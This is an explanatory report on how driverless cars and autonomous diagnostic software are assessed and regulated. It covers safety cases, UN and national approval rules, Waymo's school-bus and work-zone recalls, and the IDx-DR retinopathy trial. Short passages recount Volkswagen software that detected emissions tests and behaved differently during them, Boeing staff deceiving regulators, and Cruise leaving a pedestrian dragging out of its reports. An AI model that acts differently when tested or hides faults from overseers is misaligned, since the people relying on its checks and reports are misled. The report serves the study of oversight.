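Independent assessment can fail as a safeguard. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, according to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The Review's summary, reposted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, states that the manufacturer BAE Systems deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. QinetiQ's representatives came away with a false sense of security. An assessor needs access to the underlying evidence and enough time to challenge it.

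Haddon-Cave also complained that auditors tended to examine the process behind a safety case rather than its substance. The audit that Waymo (2025) announced has this limitation. TÜV SÜD, the company that audited Waymo's remote assistance, reviewed how Waymo manages and assesses its safety case, read its policies and interviewed staff. It confirmed that the programme followed an industry best practice and met an international standard. The audit makes it less likely that Waymo's safety case goes unused. But auditors could approve how a company collects evidence about closed lanes without noticing that the evidence included no ramp signs.

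Explicit defeaters would give those auditors something more specific to examine. A team that must list ways the closed-lane claim could fail has a reason to look for unusual closures. Waymo's columns for limitations and counter-arguments serve part of this purpose, but a company could fill them with objections that are easy to answer, so people with no stake in the release should be able to add objections of their own. Road crews would be good people to ask, for the same reason Haddon-Cave wanted to involve the people who maintained the aircraft.

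Safety performance indicators can show that a safety case is wrong even if its authors and assessors all believed it. Suppose the taxi fleet in the worked example encounters 1,000 lane closures a day. If the claim is true, the cars should enter an average of fewer than three closed lanes in four weeks. With the ramp-sign defect, they would enter about 14. Chance could hardly explain that difference, so the developer could discover the error within a month, whereas a comparison of death rates would take years.

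The developer needs to set the threshold before release. Loba and colleagues allow a threshold to be changed if experience shows that the original assumptions were wrong. This is reasonable, but it could also let a company explain away bad results. Failures are also difficult to count, because a car that does not recognise a closure would not normally record that it entered one. Some of the reports will therefore have to come from road crews, the police or staff who review the recordings.

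## How driverless vehicles are approved

Under Europe's system, called type approval, a manufacturer needs an authority's permission before it can sell a new design of vehicle. Under self-certification, the system used in the United States, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the federal standards and starts selling it, and the authority checks afterwards. Both systems developed around things that anyone can test, such as brakes, lights and seat belts. Driverless cars are harder to assess under either system, because most of the evidence that the software drives safely comes from the company that made it.

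### Who decides, and when

The American standard for car brakes requires a car to stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres. Under self-certification, the manufacturer determines for itself that the car can do this and certifies it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, may later buy one and repeat the test, but cars with bad brakes could already have been sold by then. Under type approval, an authority or a laboratory working for it tests the brakes before the first sale. In both systems, the evidence is a stopping distance, which the authority can check without relying on the manufacturer.

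No authority can measure in this way how a car will behave at a junction that nobody has described. It cannot drive the hundreds of millions of miles needed for a meaningful count of deaths, or inspect a neural network to find out which traffic cones it will miss. Newer designs are even harder to assess. In October 2026 Japan raised concerns about systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of Japan's paper, outsiders can see little of how such a model decides, may be unable to reproduce its behaviour and may struggle to find the cause of a crash.

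Under type approval, an authority can withhold permission until the manufacturer has answered its questions. NHTSA has no such approval step. The law requires its standards to be objective and measurable, and the agency has not yet written one for automated driving. A Waymo taxi is a modified Jaguar that still has its steering wheel and pedals, so it can meet the federal standards without any federal official assessing how its software drives. The states decide whether it may carry passengers, and their rules differ.

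### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved two closely matched sets of rules for automated driving systems. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that belong to a 1958 treaty, most of which use type approval and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 comes under a 1998 treaty that also includes countries without type approval, such as the United States.

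Neither has changed what manufacturers must do in every country. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted that the rules would enter into force in about a month, but the treaty notice for Regulation 185 gives members of the 1958 treaty six months from 30 July to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

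The global regulation is not directly binding. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) states that each member of the 1998 treaty is expected to begin adopting some or all of the regulation, and to explain in writing if it cannot. China's representative said that China's national rules build on the draft and add more detailed provisions. The EU already has its own type-approval rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. According to the text on EUR-Lex, these vehicles do not need equipment to monitor whether a driver is available.

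The UN rules have five main parts. Each of them leaves the authority relying on the manufacturer for something.

| Part | What the manufacturer does | What the authority does | What it cannot easily check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Sets up processes for managing risk from development to use on the road | Audits them | Whether staff follow them between audits |
| Credible test environments | Shows how well its simulations and track tests represent real roads | Judges whether they suit the claims | Each of many thousands of simulated runs |
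| Safety case | Argues from evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk | Reviews the argument and may run its own tests | Hazards that nobody has listed |
| Data recorder | Stores safety data in a standard format and explains how to interpret them | Reads the data when it needs them | What the data mean without that explanation |
| In-service reporting | Monitors its vehicles and reports dangerous events | Reviews the reports and follows them up | Events the manufacturer has missed |

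The rules also describe how the vehicle should behave, but without numerical limits. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, quotes the requirement that its driving "shall not cause a collision". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which lobbies for carmakers in the United States, objected that no driving system can meet such an absolute requirement, since sensors get blocked and cars take time to stop. It preferred the rules' other principle, the absence of unreasonable risk. It also objected to the reporting thresholds, arguing that an injury that needs "medical attention" could include one for which somebody bought a bandage at a pharmacy.

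The rules put more weight on safety cases and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, partly because a small number of tests can easily miss rare failures. Suppose the software mishandles one dangerous situation in 1,000, and an authority tests it in 100 situations chosen at random. The software has about a 90 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of passing them all. The authority would need around 3,000 tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. The manufacturer may already have run 100,000 simulations, so the authority can learn more by checking whether those were realistic than by adding another hundred of its own.

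The rules leave much for the authority to work out. Britain, which helped write them, identified requirements in Regulation 185 that have no provision for assessing them, as well as assessment provisions that match no requirement. In March 2027, about two months after approvals could begin, the forum is due to adopt its guidance on interpreting the rules, although authorities can consult the drafts before then.

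A country that accepts another country's approval of a driverless vehicle may not have to meet the rules on an authority's competence. When Switzerland asked about this, Britain replied that the rules apply only to the authority that grants the approval, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The accepting country therefore relies on the other country's officials as well as on the manufacturer. This is sensible if a few authorities become very good at assessing vehicles, but it is risky if manufacturers learn which authority is the least thorough.

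### Britain's separate permission to stop driving

Britain also uses type approval, but the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a decision about whether the people in the car may legally stop driving it, which type approval was never meant to cover. The Secretary of State for Transport can authorise a vehicle only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately, so a car that needs a person to keep watching cannot be authorised, however well it drives.

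Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, the company that is responsible for how the vehicle drives. This will often be the carmaker or the software developer. The company must be of good repute, financially sound and competent to meet its obligations, because those obligations last as long as the authorisation.

The authorisation also specifies whether the vehicle needs a user-in-charge, a person in the vehicle who is in a position to drive it but is not driving. The user-in-charge has to be fit to drive and to take over when the vehicle signals, but is largely immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself.

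If a journey has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee it and deal with problems such as a breakdown. A company selling private cars that drive themselves on motorways would need only the authorisation. A robotaxi company could be both the authorised entity and the operator, but if it sold its vehicles to a bus company, the bus company would need the operator's licence. This division makes it clearer which company the government should pursue when something goes wrong. The authorised entity has to explain why the software ran a red light, for example, while the operator has to explain why a broken-down vehicle blocked a road for an hour because nobody answered its call.

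The Secretary of State will judge whether a vehicle is safe enough by applying a Statement of Safety Principles, which is based on the Act's standard of the careful and competent driver. In June 2026 the government proposed judging vehicles by their behaviour. If it does, officials will have to decide, for example, whether a car slowed early enough for a parked van, often using recordings and simulations from the manufacturer.

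The main scheme is not yet running. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027 and would allow small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026. Such pilots can use a separate permit for automated passenger services. Before it grants a permit, the government must consult the emergency services and traffic authorities likely to be affected. A taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority. San Francisco has no such veto over robotaxis because California's state agencies issue the permits.

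### American standards written for human drivers

Many federal standards are written for vehicles with a driver behind the wheel. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined how 81 of them apply to vehicles with automated driving systems. Since March 2026 the agency has proposed changes to five standards, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). Vehicles without manual controls would no longer have to show a driver the selected gear or clear the windscreen for a driver to see out. The tyre information label, now required on the "driver's side", could go on the left side.

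A June 2026 proposal would drop the requirement for a brake operated by hand or foot, but the vehicle would still have to stop within the same distance. NHTSA says that whether the vehicle brakes at the right moment is "an independent question" about the automated driving system, and none of these proposals addresses it.

Until the standards change, a company that wants to sell rides in a vehicle without manual controls needs an exemption. Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, builds a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. It already had an exemption for demonstrations that let it carry passengers but not charge them. In September 2025 it applied for a commercial exemption from parts of eight standards. The application drew more than a hundred comments, including support from groups representing disabled people and criticism from labour unions.

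NHTSA granted Zoox the exemption on 29 July 2026. According to Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* (2026), the exemption runs until 31 July 2028 and covers features such as wipers, mirrors, sun visors and manual brake controls. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year but cannot sell any to the public. It must report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where it operates and keep all its remote operators in the United States.

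To grant the exemption, NHTSA had to find the pod at least as safe as a vehicle that met the waived standards. This finding concerns the equipment. In The Straits Times' *Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the pod's systems exceeded the equivalent requirements, but added that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would "operate appropriately". The agency can do so by tightening the exemption's conditions or withdrawing the exemption.

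A Zoox pod and a Waymo taxi both drive with no help from anyone aboard, but the pod, rather oddly, faces closer federal supervision because it has no steering wheel. NHTSA can investigate either vehicle and order a recall if it finds a safety defect, but only Zoox needed the agency's permission in advance.

Tesla has started producing the Cybercab, which also lacks a steering wheel and pedals. At the end of July, the company had not explained how it would get the car approved. Levin writes in *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides* that Tesla would need an exemption similar to Zoox's. On the day NHTSA announced the Zoox decision, it published an interim rule that makes vehicles built before an exemption eligible for commercial use. This could help a company that builds cars first and applies later. But a limit of 2,500 vehicles a year would suit a trial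 much better than the mass production Tesla plans.

NHTSA has also begun work on safety standards for automated driving systems, which exemptions leave unsettled. Morrison expects it to develop the first federal standards before the Trump administration ends in January 2029. It is funding a three-year consortium with an affiliate of SAE International to work on common standards for performance and safety. It is also updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027. The proposed topics include safety cases, safety management and remote assistance, so for now the main elements of the UN rules may be voluntary for American companies.

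In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a programme proposed in the last days of the Biden administration under which companies could have opted into closer federal oversight. Industry comments suggested that few companies would join, and safety groups thought a voluntary programme would not be comprehensive enough.

A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would go further by directing NHTSA to write safety regulations for automated vehicles, allowing developers to leave out manual controls and replacing much of the patchwork of state rules. Representative Bob Latta introduced it in February, and it had not become law when Covington reviewed it at the end of June. By then, a House committee had passed a separate surface transport bill, the BUILD America 250 Act. That bill would set federal requirements for automated lorries and buses, apparently letting some run without a human aboard,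 but would require a human operator on school buses and vehicles carrying hazardous materials.

### Checking an argument the manufacturer wrote

The American consumer group Consumer Reports (2026) supports safety cases but warned NHTSA that they could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without independent assessment. The manufacturer alone would then decide whether its system was safe enough. Type approval reduces this danger but does not remove it, because an official who reads a safety case sees only the hazards that the manufacturer looked for and the tests it chose to run.

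Approval can go wrong even when the authority has the power to refuse, as a case from aviation shows. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the US Federal Aviation Administration about flight-control software on the 737 MAX, which played a part in both of the aircraft's fatal crashes. The software could act in a much wider range of conditions than the officials assessing pilot training had been told, so they did not know what to ask.

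Fixed tests have failed just as badly, even though a measurement such as stopping distance does not depend on anyone's honesty. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could detect an emissions test and reduce the car's emissions during it. An independent laboratory repeating the official test would have got the same clean result. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on ordinary roads.

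A driving test would have the same weakness even if nobody cheated. If the engineers know that a child-sized dummy will step out from behind a parked van on the right, they will make sure the car stops for it. The car may get better at stopping for real children, but the test will no longer fairly measure how well it handles situations the engineers had not prepared for.

An authority can avoid both problems by running tests that the manufacturer has not seen. The UN rules leave room for this by letting an authority carry out its own confirmatory tests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the rules do not define these scenarios precisely and that the tests may duplicate the manufacturer's work. The concern about the cost of duplicated work is reasonable, but if an authority published every scenario in advance, manufacturers could prepare for those specific tests.

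The authority needs only a few of these tests if it chooses them well. A hundred random situations will usually miss a fault that affects one in 1,000, but if a car never recognises a certain kind of road-closure sign, a single test with that sign will reveal the fault. The authority should therefore test what the safety case leaves out. Finding those gaps takes people who know roads and software about as well as the manufacturer's engineers do.

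Such people are scarce. The Alliance says that no jurisdiction can currently assess safety cases in the depth the UN rules contemplate. This claim serves its interests, because it opposes any review before release, but the unfinished guidance suggests that it has a point. It wants NHTSA instead to audit manufacturers' documents and concentrate on monitoring vehicles after release. That would spare companies a delay, but NHTSA would still lack the experts, and the public would already be using the vehicles during the audits.

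Independent reviewers could provide some of the expertise. The Alliance wants manufacturers to be able to use their own staff as reviewers, provided they are organisationally separate from the people whose work they review. It also points out that the rules do not specify what qualifications reviewers need or who is responsible if they approve a system that proves dangerous. Using an outsider does not guarantee a sound review either. In the Nimrod case, information was kept from the independent adviser. This problem grows when one company supplies the driving software and another builds the car. A British paper for the UN group noted that approving the software separately would avoid repeated assessments, but that a supplier might withhold information from the carmaker.

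Britain's Act makes it a crime for an authorised company or licensed operator to give the government false information relevant to safety or to withhold such information. The penalty is heavier if someone then dies or is seriously injured. This should discourage the kind of deception that Boeing admitted to, but it can do nothing about hazards the company has overlooked.

Fixed tests are still useful as a minimum. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 59 percent of American adults strongly supported a "vision test" to check that automated vehicles detect people, vehicles and objects as well as a human driver would. Companies could design their cars to pass such a test, so a car that still fails should not be on the road. NHTSA could write the test as an objective standard under existing law, without having to judge companies' safety cases.

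## What happens when faults appear after release

Testing before release misses some software faults, which show up once thousands of cars are carrying passengers. California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires a company to certify, among other things, that it has driven at least 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads before it deploys driverless cars. Waymo's fleet now covers that distance in a little over two hours. A fault that occurs once in a million miles has about a 5 percent chance of appearing in 50,000 miles of testing, but it would appear about every two days in a fleet that size.

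### From an incident to a recall

First, someone has to notice that a car has done something wrong, whether the company's staff, a police officer or a passer-by with a phone. Engineers then look for the cause in the car's recordings, and the company may keep its cars off certain roads while they work. They write a software change, test it and send it to the cars over the air. NHTSA can open an investigation at any point and demand documents. The state can restrict the company's permit, and later has to decide whether to lift the restriction.

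Companies usually fix recalled robotaxis with a software update, without bringing them to a garage. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that a company that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA even if it has already fixed every car. Waymo's 2025 recall followed collisions with chains and gates, and the company had finished updating the cars months earlier. The filing still matters because it puts the cause and the remedy on public record and gives NHTSA a claim to check.

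### What crash reports leave out

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA that day and filed a formal report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). A federal order, Standing General Order 2021-01, requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. They must report serious crashes, including any in which the car hits a pedestrian, within days, and lesser ones monthly.

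The order does not cover dangerous driving that causes no crash. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that was letting children off, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report. The opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists no report from the manufacturer. The investigators reasoned that other Waymos had probably done the same, since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. Other Waymos had, but the investigators had to ask the company for the details.

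In December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) separately demanded video of incidents that Waymo had to report under the order and of those it did not. The agency also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, a number needed to turn a count of violations into a rate.

The same gap applies when a car drives into a closed lane or, as in the San Francisco power cut, blocks an ambulance. NHTSA could require companies to report a short list of easily recognised events, such as passing a stopped school bus or entering a closed road. This would avoid most of the problems with requiring reports of all near misses, which companies would define differently and which might overwhelm the agency with trivial cases.

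### School buses

Waymo's cars have a feature meant to keep them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. In mid-September 2025 most of the fleet received a software release that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After the update, a car waiting for a stopped school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, according to the recall notice Waymo filed with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Because the fault came from the feature and the new predictions working together, engineers who tested only the predictions could easily have missed it.

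Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such cases and found the cause. On 30 October a safety committee approved an urgent fix, which reached every affected car between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations but no collisions linked to the fault. On 2 December its Safety Board considered, among other things, how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided to recall 3,067 vehicles.

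In its own count, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations, including one when a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. Five came after Waymo assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. Waymo refused because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The argument for continuing was that its cars could still detect and brake for children, and that some passengers would otherwise have travelled with human drivers, who crash more often. But Waymo could have limited the suspension to the hours when school buses run, and an earlier assurance had proved wrong.

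The fix did not end the violations. The NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, about two months after every car had received the update. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, to investigate whether the recall had worked. The agency said "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

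According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), Waymo replied that it had greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is real evidence of improvement. Waymo had earlier received 12 in about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. At that rate, it would have expected about 34 more in the roughly 20 weeks that schools were open between the end of March and early November.

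However, a car can pass a bus illegally without a citation, as happened in the first case Waymo found. Waymo may also have made further changes after the recall. If so, NHTSA's claim that the November 2025 fix was inadequate and Waymo's claim that its cars now behave well could both be true. The recall's change to the car's priorities also could not prevent violations caused by wrong advice from a remote agent.

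The rate of violations per stopped school bus encountered would settle most of this. If NHTSA accepted one violation in 10,000 encounters, Waymo would need 30,000 encounters without a violation to show with 95 percent confidence, by the rule of three, that it meets this limit. If 3,000 cars each met one stopped school bus per school day, the fleet would reach that number in two school weeks. Waymo would have to find every encounter in its recordings, including any in which the software failed to recognise the bus.

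### Closed freeway lanes

After six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix in April 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had better information about planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo stated in its filing with NHTSA that the software had either failed to recognise the work zone or given more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. Better information about planned closures therefore could not have been enough.

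Elliot Slade was a passenger in a Waymo that drove through a work zone that month. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, he said that the car sped up despite flashing lights and police ahead, and that he thought he and his fiancée would die.

Waymo stopped freeway trips again on 19 May and decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software ranks work zones above other freeway hazards and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that has entered a work zone. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

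Between 1 October and 6 November, eight more Waymo cars entered closed lanes. They had failed to recognise closures marked by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong that describes Waymo's filing. On 6 November Waymo narrowed where its cars could use freeways, but on 9 November three more drove into a work zone marked with cones.

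Two days later the California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Besides the work zone incidents, the DMV pointed to a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles as they slowed traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

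Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and noted that nobody had been hurt. Eleven entries into closed lanes without a collision are only weak evidence that such entries are safe. Even if each entry had almost a one in four chance of causing a collision, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 11. The DMV also had reason for concern regardless of injuries, because the latest incidents happened after Waymo had already restricted its service and changed its software.

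Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that on 19 November Waymo filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles, including its newer sixth-generation cars, and said a day later that it was still working on the remedy. Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to work zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. This protects road crews, but whenever a specialist brakes early, Waymo has to use simulation to find out what the software would have done.

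A second recall filed that day covered a different fault. In May, a Waymo stopped at a junction when a police officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car drove on and hit another vehicle. The software had not retained the instruction to stop once the officer was out of sight. Unlike the 11 entries into closed lanes, this was a crash, which the federal reporting order covers.

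### Cruise and the missing footage

Much of what regulators know about these faults comes from Waymo's own recordings and explanations. Relying on a company's account is dangerous when it is incomplete, as Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, showed in October 2023.

On the night of 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked but ran over her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over, a fallback intended to reach a minimal risk condition, while the woman was still underneath. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph, which made her injuries worse.

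Cruise's staff met officials the next day. The DMV later said the staff had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. Lawyers hired by Cruise concluded in January 2024 that the staff had tried to play the full video, that a poor internet connection had interfered in some meetings, and that the staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

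The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. A paper from the California State Assembly records that Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver. In reports required by the federal crash-reporting order, Cruise had left out that its car dragged a pedestrian. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and, in a separate criminal case, admitted filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

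When a company controls the main evidence of a fault, investigators may not know to ask about what it leaves out. After an ordinary crash, the police can question the drivers and compare their accounts. In the Cruise crash, one driver had fled, and the victim was trapped under the Cruise vehicle, which had nobody inside. The vehicle's cameras had recorded better evidence than most witnesses could give, but Cruise controlled the recordings. Officials who saw a video that ended with the vehicle stopped had little reason to ask what it did next.

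NHTSA's letter to Waymo about school buses makes this harder. The agency demanded video of any crash from 30 seconds before contact until the car had come to a stable stop, which would have included the dragging. It also asked for video of any remote assistance and an explanation of the software's decisions. Failing to answer can cost Waymo up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

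A company that honestly reports a fault may give regulators the evidence to ban its cars. Regulators can reduce the temptation to hide faults by punishing concealment much more severely than the faults themselves. For Cruise, losing its permits was a far heavier punishment than the fine.

### New rules in California and Texas

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo after seeing it make an illegal U-turn. They couldn't write a ticket because California allowed tickets only for an actual driver, so they told the company about the "glitch" (Los Angeles Times, *Can driverless cars get tickets?*, 2025).

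Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to a robotaxi company. The DMV reviews the notice and can restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit if the company cannot fix the problem. The DMV can also limit where and how fast the cars drive, according to Jacobs in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*.

Companies must also answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds. When officials close an area because of an emergency, companies must be able to move their cars out within two minutes of receiving instructions, and no more of their cars may enter. Violations can lead to restrictions or suspension, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. These limits give officials specific requirements to enforce after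 an event like the San Francisco power cut.

The original version of California's law would have let police ticket driverless cars, but legislators weakened it. Peter Finn of the Teamsters, a union that wants human operators in driverless lorries, compared the notices that replaced tickets to "a courtesy note instead of an expensive ticket". Texas and Arizona allow police to cite a vehicle's registered owner even when nobody is inside.

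A ticket imposes a fine without waiting for an agency to act. But a few hundred dollars means little to Waymo, and a dozen violations caused by one software release are ticketed as separate offences. California's notices go to the DMV, which can look for the common cause and restrict every car. Finn's criticism would be fair if the DMV received the notices and did nothing.

Texas has since moved closer to California's approach. After robotaxis blocked emergency crews, it adopted rules that require licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Requiring a licence lets the state withhold permission to operate. In 2025 Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts and had to accept its refusal, whereas in November 2026 the California DMV could change Waymo's permit.

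### One fault and one fix for every car

Of the 24 known cases in which Waymos entered closed freeway lanes or work zones in 2026, 15 happened on three days: 19 April (five cars), 18 May (seven) and 9 November (three). If one car misreads a row of cones, others running the same software are likely to misread it in the same way until somebody changes the cones or the software, whereas one human driver's mistake is little reason to expect the same mistake from the next.

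This also weakens the evidence from a clean record. The rule of three assumes that failures occur independently. If Waymos pass 30 work zones correctly 100 times each, the result is closer to 30 successful tests than to 3,000, because the hundredth car encounters almost the same cones as the first. To show that the cars handle closures safely, Waymo needs results from many different closures.

Sharing software also makes repairs faster. Waymo installed its school-bus update across the fleet in 12 days, though finding the cause and writing the change took longer. Owners of ordinary cars can take months to bring them in for a recall.

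| Fault | First known event | Fix on every car | Recall filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 10 December 2025 |
| Entering freeway work zones | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 |
| Driving on when an officer is hidden from view | May 2026 | 6 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | Unfinished on 20 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 |

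A company can restrict its service faster than it can make any of these fixes, so it can restrict first and lift the restriction once it has shown that the fix works. Waymo stopped freeway trips the day after the seven cars drove between the cones in May, before its June fix, but it resumed them on evidence that proved too weak. With school buses, it kept driving while it repaired the software.

A fix is new software and can introduce a new fault, as the release of August 2025 did. The school-bus fix puts staying stopped for the bus ahead of getting out of another vehicle's way, so engineers have to check what the car does when a fire engine comes up behind it while it waits. They also have to test the repaired software on more than the cases that exposed the fault. A fix for closed lanes could pass every test based on the 24 known cases and still fail at an unfamiliar closure.

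## Medical decisions made without a clinician

Most medical software that reads scans advises a doctor, who looks at the same scan and can overrule it. An autonomous diagnostic system produces the result itself, and nobody qualified to read the image checks it before the patient hears it. This matters most in a clinic that has no specialist. Unlike the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study, who already had the relevant skill, a family doctor who never learned to grade photographs of the retina cannot tell whether a result is wrong. The clinic therefore depends wholly on the system for that judgement.

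The first such system in any field of medicine was IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes to the retina at the back of the eye. The disease causes more than 24,000 Americans a year to lose their sight, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should.

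### How the test works

A clinic staff member takes two photographs of each eye. The software checks their quality and prompts the staff member to retake them if necessary. After three failed attempts, the staff member widens the patient's pupils with drops. Separate detectors then search for signs such as small haemorrhages and fatty deposits, and another algorithm combines their findings within seconds. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, the doctor gets one of two results: refer the patient to an eye specialist, or screen again in 12 months.

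The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised the system in April 2018. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* puts it in class II, the middle of three risk classes. The system is intended for adults aged 22 and over who have diabetes but have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy, and it detects only disease that is "more than mild".

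These limits work much like a driverless car's operational design domain, except that the clinic has to enforce them. The software cannot detect from a photograph that a patient already has a diagnosis or complained of blurred vision that morning. It also doesn't screen for other diseases. Eleven patients in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software referred only five of them. An eye doctor looking for diabetic damage might have noticed it in the other six.

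### The trial before release

The system's maker, IDx, funded a trial at ten American primary care practices in 2017. Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. The operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training, so the trial tested the system roughly as clinics would use it. The researchers publicly registered the trial and set the criteria for success in advance, with advice from the FDA. A contractor locked the software and kept the company away from it until the data were final.

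The researchers compared the software's results with a more reliable assessment. Certified photographers took stereoscopic photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina as the images the software used, and measured the retina's thickness with a scan. Three experienced readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs without knowing the software's results, and the researchers used the majority grade.

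Both methods produced usable results for 819 patients. The software flagged 173 of the 198 who had the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it flags) was 87.2 percent, and its specificity (the share of people without it whom it clears) was 90.7 percent.

The target for sensitivity was 85 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the true figure could be a little below the target, although the formal test only required the trial to rule out a sensitivity of 75 percent or lower. Another 40 patients had no complete grading from the Wisconsin centre. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 percent.

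Most of the 25 missed cases were less advanced. The software missed 1 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, or 4 of 51 when thickness scans were also counted. A specialist would probably have missed some cases too. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies, of different patients, in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found between 33 and 73 percent of cases.

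### Errors among 1,000 patients

Partway through, the trial recruited extra high-risk patients, which made the disease more common among its participants than it would be in an ordinary practice. Of the 500 patients who joined without this recruitment, 97 (19.4 percent) had the disease. The table applies the trial's accuracy to 1,000 patients with that rate of disease, and to 1,000 in an imagined practice where regular screening has already found most cases and only 5 percent have undiagnosed disease.

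| Result | 19.4% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
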